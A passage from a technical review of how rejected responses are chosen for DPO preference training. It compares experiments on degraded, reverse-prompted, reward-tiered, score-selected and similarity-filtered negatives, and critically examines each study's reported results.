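More recent work tries to make an altered response worse in one chosen respect while keeping everything else the same. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of requirements for each prompt, such as factual accuracy, a particular format or a safety warning. One model writes a response that meets them all, then a second response of about the same length that breaks one to five chosen requirements. Another model checks that the second response breaks the chosen requirements and no others, and sends it back with comments if not. People who reviewed 100 of the pairs agreed with the labels in 92% of cases.

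Matching the lengths removes the shortcut that makes truncated negatives hard to interpret. According to the DPO formula, training on these pairs would make a model more likely to meet the requirements that the negatives break, without rewarding longer responses. Xiaoyuan Li and colleagues didn't test this, because they used the pairs only to assess base models, before any instruction training. Base models that were better at identifying the better response tended to have stronger instruction-trained versions, with a correlation of 0.91 on one benchmark. This correlation doesn't show that the pairs would make good training data.

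Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, trained on degraded images rather than degraded text. They used professional photographs as the preferred images and had an older image generator redraw the most noticeable region of each one. This usually introduced visible flaws but kept the overall layout, and they discarded pairs where the damage was negligible. Image generators trained on only 512 such pairs scored about as well as those trained with existing methods based on human preferences.

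The redrawing goes essentially one way, so the formula predicts that the preference for unflawed regions will grow without limit. The improvement is in the predicted direction, but the final scores don't isolate the effect of the degraded copies because they also reflect an earlier training stage. Weiyan Chen and colleagues first trained the generators to distinguish photographs from generated images, because the two differ too much for direct preference training on photographs to be stable.

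For models that answer questions about images, a developer can make a negative by changing the image and keeping the response. The model then learns to give the response a higher probability with the right image than with the wrong one. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing the wrong image for LLaVA-1.5-7B. DPO with text negatives alone improved the average score by 21.1% over the starting model. Two earlier methods, which add a single altered image such as a cropped copy, improved it by only 0.2% and 5.6%. Adding three random images gave 22.2%, and adding three images selected to be both difficult and different from one another gave 30.1%. Random images, like responses to other prompts, train the model to match the response more closely to its input. Most are easy to distinguish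 from the right image, which fits the small gain of about one point over text alone. The larger gain from selected images is consistent with the rule that negatives should be informative and varied. The poor results for the two earlier methods are harder to interpret because those methods also use different losses.

### Prompts that make a rejected response correct

A response that fails one prompt can be a good answer to another. For example, a prompt might ask for exactly two bullet points and the model might write a correct answer in three. The usual pair teaches the model to prefer a corrected version with two. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) worried that the model might also learn to avoid three bullet points when someone asks for them. They keep the usual pair and add a reverse one, for which a stronger model writes a new prompt that makes the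 failed response the preferred one.

Wang and colleagues sampled 6,000 responses to prompts with checkable requirements and kept those that met some requirements but not all. The same model then corrected its failures using hints, which gave 1,443 ordinary pairs. Most failures had no suitable reverse prompt, meaning a reasonable prompt that would make the failed response correct. The researchers excluded factual mistakes, unsafe content and incomplete answers for this reason, and ended up with 282 reverse pairs.

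They trained Qwen3-4B with β = 0.1 and measured how often it scored the right response higher in 146 new cases. They also tested two other ways of adding 282 pairs.

| Training pairs | Right order, original prompt | Right order, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| With 282 duplicated ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| With 282 pairs made by changing the broken requirements | 95.9% | 32.9% |
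| With 282 reverse pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% |

The optimum formula clearly fails in the first row. In theory, a pair affects scores only for its own prompt, so a fully flexible model would leave the scores under the new prompts at zero and favour neither response. The real model favoured the wrong response 93% of the time. It had learned that certain kinds of response are bad regardless of the prompt, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt.

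Reverse pairs counteract this by using each response once as preferred and once as rejected, so that only the prompt shows which one is better. The same is true of negatives taken from other prompts, but here the two prompts are so similar that matching each to the right response is much harder. The formula would predict the right order under both prompts. The result moved in that direction but fell well short, since 62.3% is not far above chance and the average difference in score under the new prompts was close to zero. Reverse pairs mostly cancelled the side effect of the ordinary pairs and taught only a weak preference in the other direction.

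The new prompts seem sound. When people saw 200 of them with the two responses in random order, the majority agreed with the intended preference in 99% of cases. A stronger model wrote and checked the prompts, so the results could reflect its peculiarities, but a test set written by a different model gave nearly the same results, with an increase from 9.3% to 61.6%.

The side effect also appeared in ordinary use. On Multi-IF, a multi-turn instruction-following test in eight languages, the starting model scored 69.45 on the third turn. Training on ordinary pairs lowered this to 66.14, while adding the reverse pairs raised it to 70.48. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the new prompts so that they no longer matched the responses, the score was 68.32. About half of the benefit over ordinary pairs therefore came from sometimes treating the failed responses as good, and the rest depended on matching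 the prompts to the responses. The ordinary pairs also lengthened the model's answers on IFBench, another instruction-following test, from an average of 1,584 tokens to 5,920. With reverse pairs the average was 2,565.

More reverse pairs weren't always better. Raising their number from two to about three for every ten ordinary pairs lowered the average IFBench score from 35.46 to 32.82, below the 34.39 for ordinary pairs alone. The two kinds of pair compete in a real network, although in theory they shouldn't because they apply to different prompts. Developers therefore have to tune the ratio between them.

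## Controlled experiments: choosing negatives from sampled responses

A developer who has several complete responses to a prompt can use the best as the preferred response and any of the others as the rejected one. Common advice is to choose a hard negative, but researchers use "hard" in three senses.

Suppose the question is "How long should I boil an egg?" and the preferred response is "About seven minutes for a soft yolk, or ten for a firm one." The response "About seventy minutes for a soft yolk, or a hundred for a firm one" is hard because its wording is similar to that of the preferred response, although any judge would rate it far lower. "Leave it in boiling water for ten minutes if you like the yolk set" is hard because a judge would rate it nearly as high as the preferred response. A response is hard in a third sense if it has a high DPO score. That score depends on how training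 has changed the model so far, so a response of any quality can be hard in this sense.

Two experiments can support opposite advice about hard negatives without contradicting each other, because a negative can be hard in one sense and easy in another.

### Negatives of higher and lower quality

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt from several sources and sorted them into tiers by their reward model scores. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, with β = 0.1 and three runs per dataset. In one set of runs, they always used the best response as the preferred one and varied the tier of the negative. In the other, they always used the worst response as the negative and varied the tier of the preferred response. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two sources of prompts. The model scored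 12.7% before this training.

| Preferred | Negative | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

They conclude that the quality of the preferred response matters most and that the quality of the negative has no consistent effect. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is a little too strong, because on UltraFeedback the win rate falls at every step as the negatives improve. So do the scores on IFEval (from 77.4 to 76.0) and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (from 64.8 to 62.5).

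The negative still matters much less than the preferred response. On UltraFeedback, moving from the worst negatives to high-reward ones raised their average reward by 5.3 and lowered performance by 2.9 points. Moving from low-reward preferred responses to the best ones raised their average reward by 4.0 and improved performance by 10.7 points. Per unit of reward, changing the preferred response had about five times as large an effect.

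This comparison has a flaw, since a better preferred response also widens the gap between the two responses. A further experiment on UltraFeedback separates the two effects by combining the preferred responses of one dataset with the negatives of another:

| Average reward, preferred | Average reward, negative | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 28.4% |
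| −3.56 | −8.08 | 29.2% |

Using worse negatives with the same preferred responses improved scores by 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Raising the average reward of the preferred responses by only 0.58, while keeping the negatives fixed, improved scores by 3.2 points. Pan and colleagues also give a larger estimate for the gap, 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the preferred responses in those comparisons weren't equally good.

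The optimum formula doesn't explain this asymmetry, because the ratio $p/q$ depends on both distributions in the same way. Suppose clear structure appears in 90% of the best responses, 70% of the high ones, 40% of the low ones and 20% of the worst. At β = 1, training with the best responses as preferred and the high ones as negatives multiplies the odds of clear structure by about 3.9, and using the worst as negatives instead multiplies them by 36. At β = 0.1 these factors are about 700,000 and 4 × 10¹⁵, so the optimal model almost always writes clearly structured answers in both cases. The formula therefore correctly predicts that the tier of the negative should make little difference. But preferring the low responses to the worst also gives a large factor at β = 0.1, about 18,000, so the formula predicts that the tier of the preferred response should make little difference too, whereas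 it made a large one in the experiment.

Most of the improvement more likely came from imitating good responses. The supervised fine-tuning run described earlier, which used the best UltraFeedback responses and no negatives, reached 35.8%. Adding the worst responses as negatives raised the score by only 0.7 points, and adding high-scoring ones instead gave a lower score than using no negatives. This comparison is rough because training with and without negatives used different learning rates.

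### Extremely bad and nearly best negatives

The worst of five responses is usually still a fairly ordinary answer. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied more extreme responses by sampling 200 for each prompt from the model they were about to train. They scored the responses with a reward model and calculated the mean reward μ and standard deviation σ for each prompt. They then picked the responses with the lowest and highest rewards and the ones closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ.

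For example, if the rewards for a prompt average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the response at μ − 2σ is the one whose reward is closest to 4. If the rewards follow a bell curve, about 2% of responses, or four or five out of 200, score lower.

Seven responses make 21 pairs. Xiao and colleagues trained four models on each kind of pair, 84 in all, and repeated some runs with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples. The model started at 23.8%, and the usual method of pairing the best of five samples with the worst raised that to 45.2%.

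| Negative | Preferred: highest reward | Preferred: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues recommend the negative at μ − 2σ, but the exact choice seems to matter little, because in the first column any negative between μ − 2σ and μ gives nearly the same result. Their practical method supports this. For developers who can't draw hundreds of samples, they suggest rejecting the worst of five random samples instead. On a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only 1.2σ below the mean, which is closer to μ − σ than to μ − 2σ, yet the method works. With this negative, all four models improved as the pool for choosing the preferred response grew from 5 to 200 samples, apart from a slight drop for one model at the last step.

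Performance drops surprisingly sharply when the rejected response is the worst in the pool. The lowest of 400 samples from a bell curve is about 3σ below the mean. Moving the rejected response from there to μ − 2σ gained seven points, while moving it another 2σ, up to the mean, changed the result by less than one. When the preferred and rejected responses were the best and worst of the same pool, the win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

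Xiao and colleagues attribute this to saturation, arguing that the loss is nearly flat when two rewards are far apart, so the model learns little from the pair. In stating it this way, they confuse two kinds of reward. The DPO loss depends on the trained model's own scores, which are all zero at the start, not on the reward model's ratings. Their measurements are more persuasive. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward responses had the lowest training loss of the six kinds they tracked, but produced a worse model than several of the others. The lowest-rated responses may have blatant flaws, such as endless repetition, so the model can learn to reject them without learning anything about ordinary answers.

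The optimum formula is partly consistent with this account. It gives an unlimited penalty to a flaw that appears only in negatives, but if the model produces that flaw in fewer than one response in 200, even that penalty barely changes its usual output.

At the other extreme, the formula predicts a weak contrast, because the preferred responses and the negatives have nearly the same features. These runs used β = 0.01, which raises every ratio to the power of 100, so in theory even a slight contrast would have a huge effect if training ran to completion, but real training stops long before then. The reward model is also more likely to misorder two responses when their rewards are close, so some of these pairs probably teach the language model to prefer the worse answer.

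### Choosing by the model's own score

An experiment with MC-PO, which favours candidates with a high DPO score, tests the third sense of "hard". Zhuotong Chen and colleagues prepared Nectar as in their token-swap test, but without the edited copies. This left five candidates for the negative, the responses ranked third to seventh, which came from different models. Ordinary DPO used one picked at random, while MC-PO picked one according to the candidate's current DPO score.

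In a single-source version of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote six responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the best. The table shows win rates against GPT-4, with Mistral Large as the judge. Each is the average of three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
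|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 25.07 (6.81) | 30.86 (0.91) | 42.01 (11.88) | 52.75 (2.00) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | 33.74 (2.51) | 35.84 (0.31) | 60.25 (2.12) | 63.77 (0.81) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.22 (1.01) | 66.90 (0.74) | 75.88 (0.79) | 76.71 (0.24) |

MC-PO had the higher average in all six comparisons, but most of the differences are uncertain. For Llama-3.1-8B-SFT on AlpacaEval 2, the gain of 2.1 points is smaller than the standard deviation between DPO runs. More strikingly, MC-PO's results varied less between runs. With Mistral, ordinary DPO's results depended heavily on the random seed.

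Part of the gain could also come from MC-PO's different optimum. Running DPO at twice the β would test this, but Zhuotong Chen and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

They also tried always rejecting the highest-scoring candidate and always rejecting the lowest-scoring one. Choosing the rejected candidate with score-based probabilities worked best. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring candidate gave poor results that varied widely between runs.

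The update weight suggests why. All candidates start with the same score, so chance determines which one the lowest-score rule selects first. Training then lowers that candidate's score, so the rule keeps selecting it. Once its score is 3 below that of the preferred response, the weight on the pair is σ(−3), or about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a candidate that training hasn't touched. Most of the training therefore goes to a response the model has already learned to reject.

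The earlier calculation for MC-PO's optimum extends to these rules. Suppose an algorithm picks candidates from a large pool μ with weights proportional to $e^{ks}$, so that $k = 0$ is a random choice and $k = 1$ is MC-PO. (Here μ is the distribution of candidates, not a mean reward.) Then

$$s = \log\frac{p}{\mu} - ks, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+k}\log\frac{p}{\mu}$$

A large positive $k$, which approximates always taking the highest score, shrinks the scores towards zero and keeps the model near the reference. When $k$ is below −1, the process has no stable end point, because a response whose score falls becomes a negative more often, which lowers its score further. The poor and erratic results of the lowest-score rule fit this prediction. The formula is less useful for comparing the other two rules on Nectar, where the top-ranked response is never among the candidates and the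 optimum isn't finite.

In a further test, Zhuotong Chen and colleagues repeatedly removed the best remaining candidates until only the lowest-ranked response was left. Results declined for both MC-PO and the highest-score rule. Having better responses among the negatives therefore seems to have helped on this dataset.

### Avoiding negatives that resemble the preferred response

Some early work gave the opposite advice about similarity. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced Self-Contrast, a method that needs a dataset of good responses but no judge. It first trains the model to imitate these responses, then has it write 32 of its own for each prompt. It compares these samples with the dataset's response using numerical text representations, as Feng and colleagues did. It discards the most similar samples, since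 they may be equally good, and draws its negatives from the rest.

The first round of SPIN, described earlier, is a clean comparison because it uses the same preferred responses, and its negative is a random sample from the same model. The table shows results for Mistral 7B on three datasets. MT-Bench is a chat test scored out of 10. For HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a reward model compared the model's answers with those in the dataset.

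| Negatives per prompt | UltraChat, MT-Bench | Nectar, MT-Bench | HH-RLHF, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| One random sample | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| One dissimilar sample | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Eight dissimilar samples | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Sixteen dissimilar samples | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

The filter improved all three results, but a stricter filter wasn't always better. Liu and colleagues varied the share of samples they kept, from all of them down to one in sixteen. As the share fell, a larger fraction of the negatives scored below the dataset's response on a reward model. But when they kept only the most dissimilar samples, the MT-Bench score fell. They explain that such responses are often irrelevant to the question, which makes them too easy to reject. They settled on keeping a quarter of the samples for the two chat datasets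 and three quarters for HH-RLHF.

With random samples, $q$ is the reference distribution, and the formula gives the same target as for SPIN. Filtering lowers $q$ for responses like those in the dataset. Suppose answers of a certain kind make up 60% of the dataset and 30% of the model's samples, so $p/q$ is 2. If the filter removes two thirds of these samples, they make up 12.5% of the remaining negatives and the ratio rises to 4.8. Filtering therefore pushes the model harder towards the dataset's answers in any feature that affects the similarity score, whether or not that feature makes an answer better.

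### Using several negatives for each preferred response

In Self-Contrast, going from one negative to eight helped on every dataset, but going from eight to sixteen clearly helped only on HH-RLHF. Liu and colleagues explain this statistically by assuming that good responses to a prompt are similar while bad ones differ in many ways, so most of the randomness in a training step comes from the negative. Averaging over several negatives reduces that randomness, but not the randomness that comes from the preferred response.

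If the two parts are independent and the negative's contribution has a variance nine times as large, one preferred response with $m$ negatives gives a gradient as precise as

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/m}$$

separate pairs. Eight negatives are worth about 4.7 pairs and sixteen about 6.4, and no number of negatives is worth more than 10. This fits the diminishing gains. However, every extra negative adds another training pair, so some of the improvement may come from training for longer.

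MC-PO is a better test because its loss can compare the preferred response with several negatives at once. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT.

| Choice of negatives | Benchmark | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74% | 33.73% | 34.36% |
| MC-PO | AlpacaEval 2 | 35.84% | 36.73% | 37.40% |
| Random | Arena-Hard | 60.25% | 61.53% | 61.16% |
| MC-PO | Arena-Hard | 63.77% | 64.53% | 66.16% |

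Extra random negatives added at most about one point, while extra negatives chosen by score added 1.6 points on one benchmark and 2.4 on the other. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues also ran DPO with the preferred response paired with each candidate in turn. This took four times as long and reached 34.18% and 59.62%, about the same as DPO with one random negative. More negatives alone were therefore not enough on this dataset, and MC-PO's advantage came from how it used them.

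### Responses from the model itself and from other models

The source of the responses can matter as much as their quality. In the version of the MC-PO experiment where all the candidates came from one model, Zhuotong Chen and colleagues report smaller gains, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. The figures only partly support this account. Compared with the gains for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT on Nectar, the gain was smaller on Arena-Hard (0.8 points against 3.5) but slightly larger on AlpacaEval 2 (2.7 against 2.1). The starting model and the prompts also differed.

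Sampling fresh responses during training helped more. With data regenerated in three batches by the latest version of the model, MC-PO reached 72.63% on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.71% on Arena-Hard. Choosing at random from the same kind of fresh samples gave 72.63% and 73.28%, so selection by score helped only on Arena-Hard.

Pan and colleagues tested a milder form of this by mixing in a few on-policy responses, sampled from the model just before training. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. If that response scored higher than the existing preferred response, it became the new preferred response and the old one became the negative. Otherwise, the sampled response became the negative.

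In a dataset that paired the best responses with low-quality ones, replacing 10% of the pairs with on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose, from 80.8% to about 82%, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points. In a dataset that paired medium responses with the worst, replacing 10% raised the win rate only from 26.7% to 27.7%. Pan and colleagues compare the 27.7% with a baseline of 25.8%, but that figure belongs to a dataset with lower-quality preferred responses. They conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good preferred responses but can't make up for poor ones.

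This procedure sometimes changes the preferred response, so it doesn't test negatives alone. It is still informative because every new negative is hard in the sense of having high reward, being either the model's best attempt out of eight or a response that had previously been the best available. Using a few of these negatives raised the win rate by almost five points, whereas using high-reward negatives from other sources throughout the dataset had lowered it.

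Mixing sources can be harmful when safety is the aim. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, built preference pairs in seven ways for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each set. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the response the highest harmfulness rating. The last column averages the results across the six models.

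| Preferred response | Negative | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice from the original dataset | Model's own sample | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's response | Model's own sample | 56% | 54% |
| Larger model's response | Model's own sample | 50% | 55% |
| Best of six similar-sized models | Worst of the same pool | 26% | 28% |
| Best of eleven models | Worst of the same pool | 30% | 22% |
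| Human choice from the original dataset | Human rejection from the same dataset | 27% | 26% |
| Best of the model's own samples | Worst of its own samples | 16% | 14% |

For every model, training on pairs made only from its own samples led to the fewest harmful answers. The choice of data hardly affected scores on five general benchmarks. A cruder measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, ranks the datasets less consistently. GPT-4o's ratings are more informative because a model can refuse without using a stock phrase.

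Yifan Wang and colleagues argue that the mixed pairs taught superficial cues. When GPT-4o's responses were the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also separate those responses from the model's own almost perfectly. When both responses in a pair came from a single model, the classifier's scores for preferred and rejected responses overlapped. Across all the datasets, safety was best when preferred and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate.

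The researchers couldn't identify the cue. One set of mixed pairs led to harmful answers 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the responses, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt.

The optimum formula predicts this kind of failure even if no single cue is responsible. Suppose GPT-4o refuses 95% of harmful requests and the model refuses 80%, while some phrase appears in 60% of GPT-4o's responses and 3% of the model's. By the formula, refusing then raises a response's score by log 4.75, or 1.6, and using the phrase raises it by 3.9. Dozens of such differences can separate the two sources, so the model can reduce the loss almost to zero without refusing more often. When both responses come from the same model and a judge picks the safer one, such phrases are about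 equally common in the chosen and rejected responses, and refusal is one of the few features that differ.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing sources, because the three worst datasets also had no judge. Their labels were based on the assumption that the human-chosen response or the stronger model's response was safer. The two datasets that pooled responses from several models did use a reward model as a judge, and their results were much closer to those for a single model. The lack of a judge could therefore account for much of the difference.

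The rejected responses in these three datasets were the model's own samples, as in Self-Contrast, which did well on HH-RLHF. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues used a reward model to score ordinary replies and didn't test how the trained model responded to attacks.

### How far the results conflict

These experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Range of negatives | Source of preferred responses | What ranks or filters the negatives | Main test |
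|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PO on Nectar | Third to last of seven | Several models | The trained model's score | Win rate judged by Mistral Large |
| Five quality tiers | Second to last of five | Several sources | A reward model | Length-adjusted win rate |
| Levels of reward | Nearly best to last of 200 or 400 | The model itself | A reward model | Length-adjusted win rate |
| Self-Contrast | Less similar part of 32 or 64 samples | An existing dataset | Similarity of meaning | MT-Bench or a reward model |
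| Safety pairs | Own samples or the worst of a pool | Varies | Nothing, a reward model or people | Harmful answers judged by GPT-4o |

Pan and colleagues found that the choice of negative matters little, but Xiao and colleagues found large effects. Much of this disagreement can be explained by the range of negatives each study tested. If five responses were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the worst would be on average 1.2σ below the mean and the second-best 0.5σ above it. Most of that range lies on the plateau that Xiao and colleagues found, where the choice of negative makes little difference. Their large losses came from negatives beyond either end of the plateau.

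The source of the preferred responses probably matters too. A model can improve by imitating preferred responses from stronger models, whichever negatives are used. If both responses come from the model itself, it has to learn what makes one better from the contrast between them, so an unsuitable negative does more damage. None of the experiments here tested this explanation by varying the source and the negative together.

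The results of MC-PO and the tier experiment are closer than their conclusions suggest. Choosing negatives by model score raised Llama-3.1-8B-SFT's AlpacaEval 2 result by 2.1 points, and changing the tier of the negative moved the UltraFeedback result by 2.9. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues treat an effect of this size as an improvement, while Pan and colleagues treat it as minor. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differ and only the tier experiment adjusts for length. The experiments also rank negatives differently, MC-PO by model score and the tier experiment by quality. A poor response can still have a high model score if training hasn't yet made it less likely, so using such responses as negatives is consistent with both sets of results.

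MC-PO and Self-Contrast both first discard responses that are likely to be good, one by rank and the other by similarity. Both do badly when they then pick only the easiest of the remaining negatives.

The results on Nectar and UltraFeedback still conflict. On Nectar, performance fell as Zhuotong Chen and colleagues removed the better candidates, while on UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues got their best results by rejecting the worst response. Both studies ranked responses by quality, so the different senses of "hard" can't explain the conflict. Removing candidates also made the pool smaller, so the decline on Nectar may have occurred because the negatives were less varied rather than worse. Repeating the Nectar experiment with the same number of candidates at every quality level would distinguish the two explanations.

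## Comparisons of existing datasets and the recipes of released models

Developers build most preference datasets to train models, not to test ideas about negative examples. The datasets differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one choice. The comparisons can still show whether patterns from controlled experiments also appear in ordinary training.

### Quality gap relative to distance

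In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal try to predict from a dataset alone how much a model will gain from it. The name stands for distance-calibrated reward margin. For each pair they compute

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{D_{\text{edit}} + D_{\text{prob}} + 1}$$

Here Δr is a reward model's rating of the preferred response minus its rating of the negative. $D_{\text{edit}}$ is the edit distance between the two responses in tokens, and $D_{\text{prob}}$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The measure is high when the two responses differ a lot in quality but little in their tokens and log-probabilities.

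The reward model used to compute DCRM gives small reward gaps. A pair with a gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 50 has a DCRM of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. A pair with half that gap, an edit distance of 100 and a log-probability difference of 20 has a DCRM of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, so it counts as the better pair because its two responses are closer to each other.

The three types of dataset all use the 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. In the first, one model writes five responses and the reward model picks the best and the worst. In the second, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral 7B each write one response and the reward model picks the better. The third uses the same responses as the second, but Gemma's is always the preferred one because Gemma is the stronger model. The table gives the average DCRM, multiplied by 100,000, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval after DPO with β =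 0.1.

| Training data | DCRM, Llama-2-7B | Win rate | DCRM, Llama-3.2-1B | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.57% | – | 14.15% |
| Model's own responses | 4.54 | 22.36% | 7.53 | 22.80% |
| Llama-3-8B's responses | 1.82 | 19.59% | 3.81 | 27.81% |
| Gemma's responses | 2.87 | 15.89% | 3.15 | 24.57% |
| Mistral's responses | 1.59 | 15.49% | 1.68 | 19.43% |
| Gemma and Mistral, judged | 1.13 | 14.13% | 1.17 | 20.01% |
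| Gemma always over Mistral | 0.43 | 13.26% | 0.44 | 10.31% or 17.79% |

The paper gives both figures in the last cell, one in its main results and one in its appendix. The lower figure also appears in the appendix next to a different dataset, so it is probably a copying error. Huang and Goyal conclude that the fixed order leaves models worse than before training, but on the length-adjusted measure, only the doubtful figure supports that for this dataset. The raw win rates support it better, at least for Llama-2-7B, whose rate fell from 10.43% to 8.99%.

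The last two rows come closest to a controlled experiment, because only the labels differ. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in roughly 70% of pairs, so the fixed order, which always prefers Gemma's response, disagrees with it on about three labels in ten. If emoji appeared in 40% of Gemma's responses and 5% of Mistral's, a response with emoji would beat one without about 13 times as often as it lost under the fixed order. With a judge that preferred Gemma's response 70% of the time regardless of emoji, that ratio would fall to about two. Llama-2-7B learned a similar preference from the fixed order. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training, five were pieces of emoji, and most of the others were formatting marks.

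A smaller test on school mathematics had a similar result. Huang and Goyal used human solutions as the preferred responses and Llama-2-7B's own solutions as the negatives. This setup is the first round of SPIN. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's own, and the trained model also produced more digits, often in repetitive and nonsensical calculations.

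### What a correlation over a few datasets can show

Across the datasets, DCRM's correlation with the performance gain was 0.59 on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, the individual parts of the measure correlated nearly as strongly with the gain: −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability difference and 0.43 for the reward gap.

The appendix lists 13 ways of making the data. If these were 13 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.59 would run from about 0.06 to 0.86. Training more models on the same kinds of data adds points to the plot, but those points are not independent, because they share prompts, response sources and a reward model. The correlation is therefore some evidence of a positive relationship, but it does not indicate whether the combined measure predicts better than log-probability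 difference alone.

A rival explanation is that a high DCRM partly indicates on-policy data, since Llama-2-7B's own responses had by far the smallest log-probability difference, 32 compared with 74 to 226 for the other datasets in the table. The exceptions suggest that the source also matters in other ways. Llama-3.2-1B gained most from Llama-3-8B's responses, although its own had twice the DCRM. The pairs from Llama-3-8B had less than half the reward gap, but the quality of the larger model's responses may have made up for this.

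### Selecting pairs by the measure

Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to choose pairs from existing responses. Their method, called best-of-N² pairing, computes DCRM for every possible pair and selects the pair with the highest score, whereas the usual method pairs the response with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. When all the responses came from one model, best-of-N² pairing raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.05 to 3.75 points.

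The gains look larger for responses from two models, but the original datasets there had only one response from each model, while the new method chose among five. A fairer baseline picks from the same pool by reward gap alone:

| Model trained | One response each | Largest reward gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.13% | 16.20% | 16.82% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.01% | 21.72% | 24.53% |
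| Gemma-2B | 22.36% | 24.41% | 26.14% |

Taking distance into account therefore added 0.6 to 2.8 points. For Llama-2-7B's own responses, the win rate was higher without the edit distance (24.04%) than with the full measure (22.41%). Without the reward gap, the measure selects the most similar responses, and the win rate fell to 14.81%.

DCRM would probably fail for edited negatives. Swapping two tokens gives an edit distance of about 2. If the reward gap were 0.03 and the log-probability difference 20, the pair's DCRM would be about twenty times that of the ordinary pair in the earlier example. Yet training on swapped tokens left Zhuotong Chen and colleagues' model almost unusable. The datasets in the correlation mostly had average edit distances of 200 to 540 tokens, so the correlation doesn't support applying DCRM to near-copies.

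### Whether preferences describe a target or a change

Won and colleagues used existing datasets to study a different question, which is how to interpret the strength of a preference. A two-to-one preference for A over B could mean that a good model should produce A twice as often as B, or that the odds of A should double from their current value.

The two readings can imply opposite changes to the model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response, A, a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, with β = 1. On the first reading, the target for A is 0.67, so training should make A less likely. On the second, the odds of A over B rise from 9 to 18, which makes the target 0.95.

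The first reading corresponds to the score $\beta\log\pi$, which omits the reference model, and the second to DPO's usual score. In the comparison with Mistral 7B described earlier, Won and colleagues tried four values of β from 0.02 to 0.2 for each score. A 27-billion-parameter reward model rated the responses to 1,000 test prompts, and they kept the best average rating for each score. DPO's usual score gave the higher rating on both UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. They show these results in a graph without exact figures.

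They conclude that these datasets encode the change a model needs. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Removing the reference model also removes what keeps the trained model close to ordinary text, so the version trained without a reference model might have done worse for that reason, whatever the preferences mean. The choice of reward model also matters, because it determines which final model counts as better.

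If preferences do describe a change, the responses themselves don't have to be good. They only have to differ in the right direction.

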